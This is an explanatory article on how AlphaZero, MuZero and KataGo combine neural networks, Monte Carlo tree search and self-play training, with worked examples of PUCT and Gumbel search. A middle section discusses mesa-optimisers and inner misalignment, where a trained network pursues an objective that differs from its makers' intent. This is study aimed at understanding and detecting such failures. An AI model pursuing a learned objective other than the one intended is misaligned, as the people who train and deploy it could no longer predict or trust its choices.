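# AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo: what training, networks and search each contribute, and where a wrong objective could enter

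## Three optimisation processes in one game-playing program

AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo are programs that play board games better than any human. They descend from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, and share its basic design. A neural network rates the possible moves in a position and predicts the result of the game. A search procedure uses these ratings and the prediction to explore how the game might continue, then plays a move. The network learns from games that the program plays against itself.

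This design pairs a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which gives each position a numeric score. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces that pairing to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts. People wrote the evaluation functions of such programs largely by hand. Stockfish, the chess engine that AlphaZero later played, for example, added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Go programs stayed at strong amateur level for years, until DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had first learned from human expert games, beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

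AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with the rules of Go and a network with random weights. After 72 hours of training, their program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero came later the same year. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the parts specific to Go, such as rotating and reflecting each board to get eight training positions from one, and applied a single algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each.

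*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed the rules from the search as well. MuZero learns its own model of what follows from a move, so the method can be used on video games for which the programmers supply no simulator.

KataGo was developed outside DeepMind. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept AlphaZero's general scheme but reduced the computation it needed. KataGo played 4.2 million training games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, whereas AlphaZero had used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games. Wu also put the code and the trained networks online, so anyone can experiment on KataGo. Outsiders know the DeepMind programs through papers, published games and replications such as Facebook's ELF OpenGo.

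| System | First described | Games | Rules | Code and trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | Given | Closed |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Chess, shogi, Go | Given | Closed |
| KataGo | 2019 | Go, with varying board sizes and rules | Given | Open |
| MuZero | 2019 | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | Learned | Closed, apart from pseudocode |

"Learned" needs a qualification, because MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the current position. It has no such list only in the continuations it explores.

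### Positions, trees and the network

A position is all the information needed to continue the game under its rules: the pieces on the board, the side to move and, in chess, some history, such as whether a king may still castle. Each legal move leads to a new position, which has legal moves of its own. Together these positions form the game tree, with the current position at its root. The tree grows very fast. In Go, the first stone can go on any of 361 points and the reply on any of the remaining 360, so there are about 130,000 possible sequences for the first two moves alone. A program can't follow every branch to the end of the game, so it needs a way to choose which branches to examine and a way to judge a position without playing it out.

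The network supplies both. It is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues write it as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, a probability for each legal move; another name for it is the prior, since it exists before any search. The output $v$ is the value, a prediction of the result on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. In Go, where draws hardly arise, a value of 0.5 amounts to a 75% chance of winning. The raw network is the network playing its most probable move with no search at all.

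The network's weights start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. Gradient descent improves them. The training program compares a batch of predictions with their targets and measures the total error as a single number. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with another batch. The targets come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides. The result of each game is a target for every position that occurred in it. The search supplies a target for the policy, an assessment of the possible moves based on more computation than the policy's own prediction at the time.

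### What each process adjusts, and against what score

Gradient descent changes the network's weights slowly. AlphaZero's chess training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each and used 44 million games over nine hours; its Go training used 21 million games over 34 hours. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce a loss that measures how far the network's value estimates are from the actual results and how far its policy is from the move probabilities produced by the search. The weights are fixed after training, so later matches don't change them.

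The search works on one position at a time and does not change the network's weights. All these programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds part of the game tree through simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position and ends with one new evaluation, normally by the network. The search records how often each move has been tried and the average score of the positions beyond it. A formula called PUCT combines these records with the policy to direct the next simulation. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, which took 40 milliseconds in chess and 200 in Go. In matches, with a minute per move and 80,000 positions per second, a single chess move could be based on nearly five million evaluations.

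The score in this case is the network's value estimate, averaged over the positions explored. The rules supply the true result only where a simulation reaches the end of a game. For most of the tree, the search maximises a forecast of winning, so its estimate of the result can be no more certain than that forecast.

The network's calculation, a single pass from a position to a policy and a value, sits between gradient descent and search. It takes well under a millisecond on average and changes neither the network's weights nor the search's visit counts, and nobody specified a score for it to increase. The network belongs among the three processes because gradient descent optimised it, selecting its weights from an immense space of alternatives. Whether the pass also optimises something while it runs is an open question.

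Better network predictions make the search stronger, and a stronger search produces better games and better targets for the next round of training. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as "its own teacher". This circularity matters when looking for a wrong objective, because the network trains partly on the move probabilities that the search produces, the search relies on the network's predictions, and only the result of a finished game comes from outside the loop.

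### Strength in Elo points

To say what each process adds to playing strength, one needs a common scale. The Elo system, which chess players adopted first, gives each player a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts their results. A player with a lead of $d$ points should score, as a share of the points available,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 gives 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1.

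In the final tournament that Silver and colleagues ran for AlphaGo Zero, they rated it at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, a sister program that had also used human games, at 4,858. The 327-point lead corresponds to an expected $10^{327/400}$, or about 6.6, wins for every loss, which is 87% of games. In a separate match with much longer thinking times, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100.

The fit is good, but ratings hold only for a particular pool of opponents and a particular thinking time, and draws compress them. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That is 64 points out of 100, which converts to a lead of only about 100 Elo, even though Stockfish never won a game. A 100-point lead therefore does not represent the same superiority in chess as in Go. The AlphaZero paper also prints the formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten. Read literally,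 this would turn a 400-point lead into a 73% chance of winning. The AlphaGo Zero paper equates a 200-point lead with a 75% chance, which agrees with the power of ten.

### Optimised for a goal, or optimising for one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The paper gives a bottle cap as an example of something that serves its purpose well without being an optimiser. The cap keeps the water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but it does no searching itself. Gradient descent, which searches through weights, and MCTS, which searches through continuations, are both optimisers by this definition, and programmers wrote both.

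The network might be a large set of well-tuned rules of thumb that, like the bottle cap, does no optimising of its own. Or gradient descent might have produced weights that carry out their own search within a single pass through the network. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model of the second kind a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). It runs an optimisation process whose objective it acquired in training.

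There are arguments for and against expecting game-playing networks to learn a search of their own. Chess and Go branch so widely that most positions are new, and a general search method handles new positions better than a stock of prepared answers. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network which played chess well with no built-in search would have to learn something like a tree search internally. But these programs already have a hand-written search, so learning another would improve their play less. On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger said that one might still form inside AlphaZero's or MuZero's networks if the built-in search were not the kind the problem needed. Hubinger had no idea how often trained networks are mesa-optimisers, but guessed that most at the time were not. Researchers have since begun to look inside game-playing networks for signs of learned search.

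The base objective is the criterion by which training selects weights. In the board games it is chiefly the final result, and in Atari it is the points scored. A misaligned objective is any quantity that some part of the system in effect optimises and that differs from what the makers intended. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a failure of outer alignment, where the base objective misses the makers' intention, from a failure of inner alignment, where training produces a mesa-optimiser whose objective differs from the base objective. AlphaGo Zero had a harmless outer gap, since it trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite score even when a game stops early, while its tournament games were scored under Chinese rules.

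These programs have another weak point, which does not require a mesa-optimiser. Their hand-written search maximises a learned value. As Hubinger put it on AXRP, training learns an objective and the search then runs explicitly over it. Where the learned value differs from the real chance of winning, the search may favour moves that score well but are less likely to win.

### A wrong objective or a plain mistake

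A lost game is poor evidence of a wrong objective, because weak players who want to win also lose. On AXRP, Hubinger gives the example of a program that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. The experimenter then puts it in larger mazes and moves the arrow to a random spot. If the program gets lost, it lacks skill. If it heads efficiently for the arrow and ignores the exit, it has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong objective. In the original mazes, a program that seeks exits behaves identically to one that seeks arrows, so we cannot infer the objective from perfect performance in training.

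Silver and colleagues report that after three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated greedily on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. Judging from these games, the program could have had capture as its objective, or it could equally have been playing to win but judging positions badly, because it had learned little so far except that captures and victories tend to go together.

Positions in which a capture loses the game would help to distinguish a program that misjudges positions from one that pursues captures for their own sake. If the program captures and its value output forecasts a win, the forecast is wrong. If it forecasts a loss and the program still captures with a better move available, something other than the predicted result is driving the choice. Longer searches would also help, because a mistake caused by shallow search should become less common as simulations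 increase, whereas a program that pursues captures should get better at them, making sacrifices and preparing many moves ahead in positions unlike any from its training.

A forecasting error is hard to separate from a misaligned objective when the error is systematic. Misjudging a single position is a mistake, but if the value output overrates captured stones everywhere, the search in effect maximises captures. That meets the definition of a misaligned objective even if the network contains no aim.

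The diagnosis "it wants captures" is useful only if it predicts moves in new positions better than "it plays to win and misjudges captures" does. This test is needed because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, any behaviour maximises some objective if the objective can be defined as doing exactly what the system does. By that standard, even a bottle cap succeeds at behaving like a bottle cap. Even a successful prediction wouldn't show whether the network contains a mesa-optimiser, since a fixed habit and an inner search can produce the same moves. To find out, someone has to examine the computation inside the network.

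## How the search chooses a move

The search is easier to inspect than the network because it has few settings, and anyone with the network's outputs can reproduce the search's choices with a calculator. AlphaZero, KataGo and MuZero use almost the same search procedure.

### One simulation

The search tree stores three numbers for each legal move $a$ in every position $s$ the search has examined. They are the move's prior $P(s,a)$, the number of simulations $N(s,a)$ that have gone through the move, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions those simulations reached, seen from the side making the move.

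A simulation starts at the root with selection. The search takes the move with the highest PUCT score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

Here "arg max" means the move that makes the bracket largest. The sum over all legal moves $b$ is the number of simulations that have already continued from this position. The exploration constant $c$ is a positive number set by the builder. $Q$ is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the bracket is a bonus proportional to the prior. It shrinks as the search visits the move and grows slowly as the search visits other moves, so a move that has been passed over gains relative to the others until the search returns to it.

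The search follows the chosen move to the next position and applies the formula again, this time for the opponent, continuing down the tree until it picks a move with no visits. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes the next step, expansion, in which the search adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The network's policy supplies the priors for the moves available there, and their $N$ and $Q$ start at zero. The network's value is a single number that evaluates the position, and it is the only new information the simulation adds about who is winning. Older Monte Carlo programs instead played random moves from this point to the end of the game, which is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from.

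Finally, the search passes the value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and including the value in that move's average. The value's sign flips at each step because a position worth 0.4 to White is worth −0.4 to Black.

According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, detect when the game is over, and score it. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search backs up the actual result instead of a network estimate.

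When the search finds an exact result, such as checkmate, it only adds that result to the move's average. Suppose 100 simulations have given a move an average of 0.40, and the search then discovers a reply that forces checkmate. Each simulation through that reply contributes −1, so it takes 40 of them to bring the average down to zero. A minimax search such as Stockfish's, which assumes the best reply at every turn, would mark the move as lost at once. Silver and colleagues argue that the delay is worth accepting because averaging over many positions tends to cancel a neural network's occasional large errors, whereas minimax carries the largest error straight to the root.

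### From visits to a move

When the simulations run out, the search turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities, the search policy:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the policy favours the most-visited move. At $\tau = 1$, each move's probability equals its share of the visits, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. AlphaZero drew its moves in proportion to visits during training, so that games varied, and played the most-visited move in matches.

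The search chooses a move by visit count rather than average value because a high average may rest on one lucky evaluation. A move with hundreds of visits has normally kept a good score while the search examined replies to it. However, visit counts lag behind changes in value.

### A worked example with three moves

In a position with three legal moves, the network might give A a high probability, B a lower one and C almost none, even though C is the best move.

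| Move | Prior | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that every simulation through a move returns the value shown. In a real search, the values would shift as the tree deepened. The exploration constant is 1.1, as in KataGo, and an unvisited move counts as having value 0.

Before the first simulation all three scores are zero, and the tie goes to A, which has the highest prior. For the second simulation, A scores $0.10 + 1.1 \times 0.70 \times \sqrt{1}/2 = 0.485$, B scores $1.1 \times 0.25 \times \sqrt{1} = 0.275$, and C scores 0.055. A gets the second and third simulations. By then A's bonus has shrunk enough for B to overtake it, 0.476 to 0.433, so the fourth simulation goes to B. The search then alternates between A and B for a long time.

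Meanwhile, C's score depends only on its prior and the total number of simulations. After 45 simulations, 19 through A and 26 through B, the scores are 0.358 for A, 0.368 for B and $1.1 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{45} = 0.369$ for C. Simulation 46 is the first to try C. It returns 0.60, which raises C's score to 0.79, and the next 127 simulations all go through C.

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Average value at these shares |
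|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 12 | 13 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 19 | 26 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 19 | 26 | 15 | 0.31 |
| 72 | 19 | 26 | 27 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 19 | 26 | 55 | 0.43 |
| 800 | 43 | 26 | 731 | 0.56 |

A program that stopped at 60 simulations would still play B, even though C's value in the tree was already 0.60. C becomes the most-visited move at simulation 72, and by 800 it has 91% of the visits.

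C's quality had no influence on when the search first tried it. Had C been a blunder worth −0.9, it would also have waited until simulation 46. The prior decides what gets examined, and values matter only afterwards. If the leading move's score is $S$, an unvisited move with prior $P$ and assumed value 0 has to wait for roughly

$$N \approx \left(\frac{S}{c\,P}\right)^2$$

simulations. The square makes low priors very expensive. Lower C's prior from 0.05 to 0.01, give the difference to A, and the wait grows from 45 simulations to about 800, the whole of AlphaZero's training budget for a move. The search can correct a prior that is merely too low. When the prior is close to zero, the correction may never come within the time available, and the program will go on missing a move that it would value correctly if it looked.

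### Expected value minus a penalty for leaving the prior

PUCT began as a hand-made rule, loosely inspired by the mathematics of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what it approximately maximises. Write $N$ for the total number of simulations through a position and $|A|$ for the number of legal moves. They define each move's visit share with one extra visit per move, to avoid dividing by zero:

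$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1+N(a)}{|A|+N}, \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

With these definitions the PUCT score becomes $Q(a) + \lambda_N P(a)/\hat\pi(a)$, so a move's bonus is large when its visit share is small compared with its prior. Grill and colleagues then show that the visit shares follow the solution of this problem:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_y \left[\, \sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)} \,\right]$$

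Here $y$ is any probability distribution over the moves. The first sum is the expected value of playing according to $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when $y$ equals the prior. The search thus approximately maximises expected value minus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda_N$, for departing from the network's prior.

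The solution has a simple form,

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two results link it to the search. PUCT always picks the move for which a small increase in visits would raise the objective fastest, and the picked move never has more than its ideal share. Each simulation therefore tops up a move that is at or below its ideal.

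The three-move example supports this. After 45 simulations, with C still valued at 0, the ideal shares are 40% for A, 58% for B and 2.10% for C. The actual shares, counted in the same way, are 42%, 56% and 2.08%. C has just fallen below its ideal share, and the next simulation goes to it. After 800 simulations, the ideal shares are 5.4%, 3.2% and 91.4%, and the actual shares are 5.5%, 3.4% and 91.2%.

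For large $N$ the weight $\lambda_N$ is close to $c/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes about four times as many simulations. In the example it is 0.27 after 10 simulations, 0.15 after 45 and 0.04 after 800. After five million evaluations, which AlphaZero could run for a single match move, it would be about 0.0005, and the choice of move would depend almost entirely on the values. The penalty never disappears, though. Because $y(a)$ is in the denominator, giving no share to a move with a positive prior would make the penalty infinite, so even a clearly bad move still gets an occasional visit.

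A short search largely reproduces the network's move probabilities, and a long one maximises the network's value estimates. The same code and network therefore optimise for measurably different objectives depending on how long the search runs, which matters when looking for a misaligned objective.

The actual shares only approximate the ideal ones. Grill and colleagues show that the gap is at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$ if the ideal shares stay fixed while the search runs. For three moves and 800 simulations, that is 0.25 percentage points. For Go, with 362 possible moves including the pass, it is 31 points, which guarantees very little. The values can also be wrong or missing. The search delayed trying C mainly because C's value was missing. If the formula used C's true value of 0.60 after 45 simulations, C's ideal share would be 67%.

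Grill and colleagues tested the theory by replacing the visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the exact version did much better at 5 simulations per move, but the two were comparable from about 24 on, with the exact version only slightly ahead at 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the network's training target. A plausible reason is that five visits give only coarse fractions and leave most actions with a share of zero.

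### Settings, and the signs that one is wrong

A higher exploration constant makes the search find good moves sooner but waste more visits on weak ones. In the three-move example, doubling it to 2.2 moves C's first visit up to about simulation 26, but C has only 83% of the visits after 800 simulations. Halving it to 0.55 delays the first visit to around simulation 130. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, used 1.5 for training games and 1.0 for matches, where there is less reason to explore. The constant is too low if longer searches keep finding good moves that shorter ones never visited, and too high if visits stay spread out close to the prior even though the values clearly differ.

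When all moves have equal values, PUCT distributes visits roughly in proportion to the prior, so training on the visits leaves the policy largely unchanged. In informal tests, Wu found that this property seemed important for the policy to converge, and that replacing PUCT with other formulas could disrupt training even when they won more matches.

During training, adding noise at the root can lead the search to try moves it would otherwise neglect. Before each search, the program mixes the priors at the root with a random set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. KataGo's mix is 75% prior and 25% noise. AlphaZero set the distribution's parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. A small parameter concentrates the noise on a few moves, which differ from search to search. If C received 80% of the noise,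 its prior would rise from 0.05 to 0.24, and the search would try it on the fourth simulation.

With too little noise, self-play games resemble one another and moves with low priors go unexamined, so the network can't learn when they are good. Trudeau and Bowling point out that too much noise makes the program play weaker moves and learn from them. Even with noise, the search may neglect a good move whose first evaluation is bad. If the first evaluation of C had been −0.20, the search would not have returned to it for about 350 simulations. Wu saw this problem in early tests of KataGo and added forced playouts, which set a minimum number of visits for any root move that the search has tried.

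The value assumed for unvisited moves greatly affects the search. AlphaZero assumes zero, which means a draw. If all three values in the example are lowered by 0.5, as if the player were losing, an untried move looks better than anything the search has seen, and C gets its first visit on simulation 4. If all three are raised by 0.3, C isn't visited until about simulation 130. The differences between the moves are the same in every case, so it is the fixed zero that makes the search broad in bad positions and narrow in good ones. A builder can detect this fault by comparing how many root moves get visits in winning and losing positions.

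In KataGo, an unvisited move starts at the parent's average value minus $0.2\sqrt{P_{\text{explored}}}$, where $P_{\text{explored}}$ is the total prior of the moves already tried, so the deduction grows as the search covers more of the prior. KataGo drops the deduction at the root when noise is on. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) compared starting unvisited moves at zero with starting them at an estimate based on the moves already visited. The estimate gave clearly better results in 9×9 Go and in four Atari games, but not in Othello, perhaps because Othello often has so few legal moves that the search reaches them all.

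With too few simulations, the visit shares stay close to the prior and the search adds little. When Braun tested one fixed chess network against the same opponent, its score rose from 32% at 200 simulations per move to 75% at 1,600. Comparing the moves chosen by short and long searches is a more direct way to check whether the budget is large enough. At 600 simulations, Braun's program chose the same move as it did at 10,000 in only 72% of positions. If doubling the budget often changes the chosen move, the budget is still too small. Once the choice has settled, more simulations mostly make the search slower.

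Programs often save time by running several simulations at once, but each then starts without the others' results. Braun found that running sixteen at a time lowered playing strength by about 235 Elo points in a search of 100 simulations and by about 45 in a search of 1,000, though the smaller drop was within the matches' margin of error. A heavily parallel search can therefore be much weaker than its simulation count suggests, especially when that count is low.

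### Gumbel search for small budgets

A search should at least choose moves that are worth as much, on average, as a move drawn at random from the prior. Researchers call this policy improvement. In the three-move example, drawing from the prior gives an average value of $0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.175$. PUCT's first three simulations all go to A, which is worth 0.10, and choosing moves in proportion to their visits doesn't beat the prior until the fifth simulation. A search of two or three simulations therefore makes play worse, even though every value it used was correct.

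Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) showed in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that this failure is general when the search can't visit every root move. Dirichlet noise does not cure it, since noise can also spoil a prior that was already right. They also noted that PUCT descends from a method that tries to get a good result from every trial, whereas at the root only the final choice matters, so simulating a bad move does no harm beyond the time it takes.

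Their replacement begins by choosing candidate moves. The program takes the logarithm of each move's prior probability, up to a constant, and adds to each a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Picking the move with the highest total is exactly the same as drawing one move from the prior, and picking the top $m$ totals is the same as drawing $m$ different moves without putting any back.

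The program then divides its simulations among the candidates by Sequential Halving. It gives every candidate the same number of simulations, discards the worse half, and repeats with those that remain. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which uses the method to design chemical processes, gives a schedule for 200 simulations. Sixteen candidates get 3 simulations each, then eight get 6, four get 12 and two get 28, so each of the last two gets 49 in total.

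To rank the candidates, the program uses

$$g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(Q(a))$$

where $g(a)$ is the same random number as before and $\sigma$ is any function that increases with the value. Danihelka and colleagues used $\sigma(Q) = (50 + N_{\max})\,Q$ for board games, where $N_{\max}$ is the visit count of the most-visited move. As in Grill and colleagues' formula, values outweigh the prior more and more as visits accumulate.

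The proof of improvement starts with the totals without $\sigma$, where the highest belongs to a move drawn from the prior. Adding $\sigma$ can change the winner only if the new winner has a higher value, because the other two terms have a higher sum for the old one. So the final choice is at least as good as the draw from the prior for every set of random numbers, and therefore also on average.

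With two simulations in the three-move example, C is among the candidates 18% of the time. If the program plays the better of the two moves it tried, its average result is 0.355, about twice the prior's average and far above PUCT's 0.10.

Danihelka and colleagues also changed the network's training target, because visit counts make a poor target when most moves have no visits. Their target is proportional to $P(a)\,e^{\sigma(Q(a))}$, where $Q(a)$ is the search value for a visited move and an estimate of the position's overall value for an unvisited one. An unvisited move is therefore treated as average and doesn't lose probability merely because the search never reached it.

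On 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. Both used 800 simulations in their evaluation games, so the result is about training quality and does not show that 2 simulations are enough for strong play. On full-size Go and chess, the Gumbel versions matched or exceeded the originals when trained with 400 simulations per move.

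More simulations still help when the number of training games is fixed. In the MiniZero experiments, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary AlphaZero with 200 simulations learned to play 9×9 Go and Othello better than Gumbel versions with 2 or 16. But a round of Othello training took 379 seconds with 200 simulations and only 23 seconds with 2. In the same amount of time, the two-simulation version trained for about sixteen times as many rounds and reached similar strength.

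Gumbel search relies on the prior to choose which moves to examine, though adding random numbers gives unlikely moves a better chance. Danihelka and colleagues turned this randomness off when they measured playing strength in Go. Without it, the candidates are simply the moves with the highest priors. If there are sixteen candidates, a good move ranked seventeenth is never examined at the root, however long the search runs, whereas PUCT would eventually examine it.

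The guarantee also assumes correct values. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control*, a 2026 paper that uses Gumbel search to control continuous movements, lists reliable value estimates and correct backups as conditions for improvement. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, relax the assumption. Their rule scales down each move's estimated advantage over the current policy according to how uncertain the estimate is, so an uncertain high value changes the policy less. Adding the rule to Gumbel AlphaZero improved its overall performance across chess and 9×9 Go. However, the derivation assumes that the errors are random and centred on zero. A network that consistently overrates the same kind of position violates that assumption, and how the search handles such errors has to be tested on real networks.

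## How self-play trains the network

The search takes the network's priors and values as given, so errors in them limit what it can find. The network learns both from self-play games, and the search supplies half of the training signal.

### One round of the loop

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with three processes that ran at the same time. One played games, one adjusted the weights, and one tested new versions of the network.

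The playing process uses the best network so far for both sides. It plays 25,000 games per round and runs 1,600 search simulations before each move, with noise added at the root. For the first 30 moves of a game, it chooses each move at random with probability proportional to its visit count. After that, it plays the most-visited move.

At each turn the program stores the position $s$ and the search policy $\pi$. When the game ends, it adds the result $z$ to each record, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost. A game of 200 moves yields 200 search policies but only one result, copied 200 times with alternating sign.

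To save time, the program resigns games that look lost. A mistaken resignation puts a false result into the data, so Silver and colleagues disabled resignation in 10% of games. They used these games to set the resignation threshold, keeping the share of games that the program resigned but could have won below 5%.

The training process draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games (twenty rounds' worth) and takes one gradient step per batch. After every 1,000 steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. A new network only as strong as the current best would win that many by luck about 2% of the time.

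AlphaZero has no such test. It keeps a single network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest weights. KataGo kept a lighter version, in which a new network must win at least 100 of 200 games.

### The loss for one position

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero adjust the weights to reduce the same loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

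The first term is the squared error of the value. The second, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search visited often. The third is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant ($10^{-4}$ in AlphaGo Zero). This discourages the large weights that a network tends to develop when it memorises its training data.

The three-move position from the search example can serve again. The network gave A, B and C priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a search of 800 simulations gave them 5.4%, 3.3% and 91.4% of the visits. Suppose the network's value was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The value term is

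$$(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$$

and the policy term is

$$-(0.054\ln 0.70 + 0.033\ln 0.25 + 0.914\ln 0.05) \approx 0.02 + 0.05 + 2.74 = 2.80$$

which makes 3.44 before the penalty on the weights. Almost all of it comes from C, the move that the search favoured and the network had nearly ruled out. The policy term can't reach zero, because even a perfect copy of the search policy would score 0.35.

The network gives each move a raw score, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a move's score is $p(a) - \pi(a)$, which is +0.65 for A, +0.22 for B and −0.86 for C. Gradient descent moves each score against its slope, so it lowers the scores of A and B and raises C's.

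If the player had lost, the value term would have been 1.44 and the policy term would have been the same, because the policy target doesn't depend on who won. The game's outcome can affect the policy only through the layers that the two outputs share, or by changing the value, which then changes the results of later searches.

A single result is also a very noisy target. If players win 60% of the games that pass through positions like this one, the best possible value is 0.2, and a network that outputs exactly 0.2 still has an average value loss of 0.96. The network needs results from many games to learn whether 0.2 was right.

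Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks for policy and value. Silver and colleagues compared this design with a single combined network on a fixed set of self-play games. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately, but it had a smaller value error and added around 600 Elo to playing strength. Part of the gain came from faster evaluation, but they attributed more of it to the network having to learn features useful for both tasks.

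### What has to hold for a round to improve play

The loop is an approximate form of policy iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly works out the value of every position under the current policy, then changes the policy to pick the highest-valued move in each position. In a finite game small enough to list in a table, policy iteration gets the last moves right first. Their values are then correct, so the next round gets the moves before them right, and correct play spreads backwards to the opening.

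Go and chess have too many positions to store in a table, so a network replaces the table and has to generalise from the positions it was trained on. The results of sampled games replace exact values, and search replaces picking the best move. Each replacement loses a guarantee, so improvement depends on conditions that may not hold.

One condition is that the search policy must beat the prior. Danihelka and colleagues state the requirement for the move a program plays. Applied to the training target, it reads

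$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a p(a)\,q(a)$$

where $q(a)$ is the true value of a move. In the example, 800 simulations raise the average from 0.175 to 0.56. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 episode about rebuilding AlphaGo, puts it more strongly: the search suggests a strictly better action at every move. That is too strong for searches that leave some root moves unvisited. The episode is right about another advantage. A program that learns only from results has to work out which of its 200 moves deserved the credit, whereas the search gives it a separate target for each one.

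A target can satisfy the inequality and still train the network to drop the best move. With a budget of 25 simulations, the search visits A 12 times, B 13 times and C never, so the target is 48%, 52% and 0%. Its average value, 0.20, is higher than the prior's 0.175, but it gives no probability to C, the best move. If training moves the priors halfway to the target, C's falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and the next search would need about 155 simulations, rather than 45, to try C. Each further round lowers C's prior again and raises the number of simulations needed to try it.

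At 60 simulations, the same loop works in C's favour. C gets 15 visits, so its training target is 25%. Once the network has learned that target, the next search tries C on its fifth simulation and soon gives it most of the visits. A modest difference in the number of simulations therefore determines whether training promotes a neglected move or suppresses it. The search adds noise at the root largely to keep training from suppressing such moves.

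A better target can also help. Visit counts take time to reflect a discovery, whereas the exact solution from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* uses the new value at once. After 60 simulations, it gives C about 70%, compared with 25% from visit counts. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that this solution makes the selection scores of all moves equal. The solution still depends on the values, and it can't credit a move that the search has never evaluated.

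The values have to be accurate too, at least in the positions the search reaches. They reflect games between recent versions of the program, some up to twenty rounds old, so they lag behind the current player. Finally, the network has to learn the target without getting worse elsewhere. This condition is clearest in a method that other researchers developed at the same time.

### Expert Iteration

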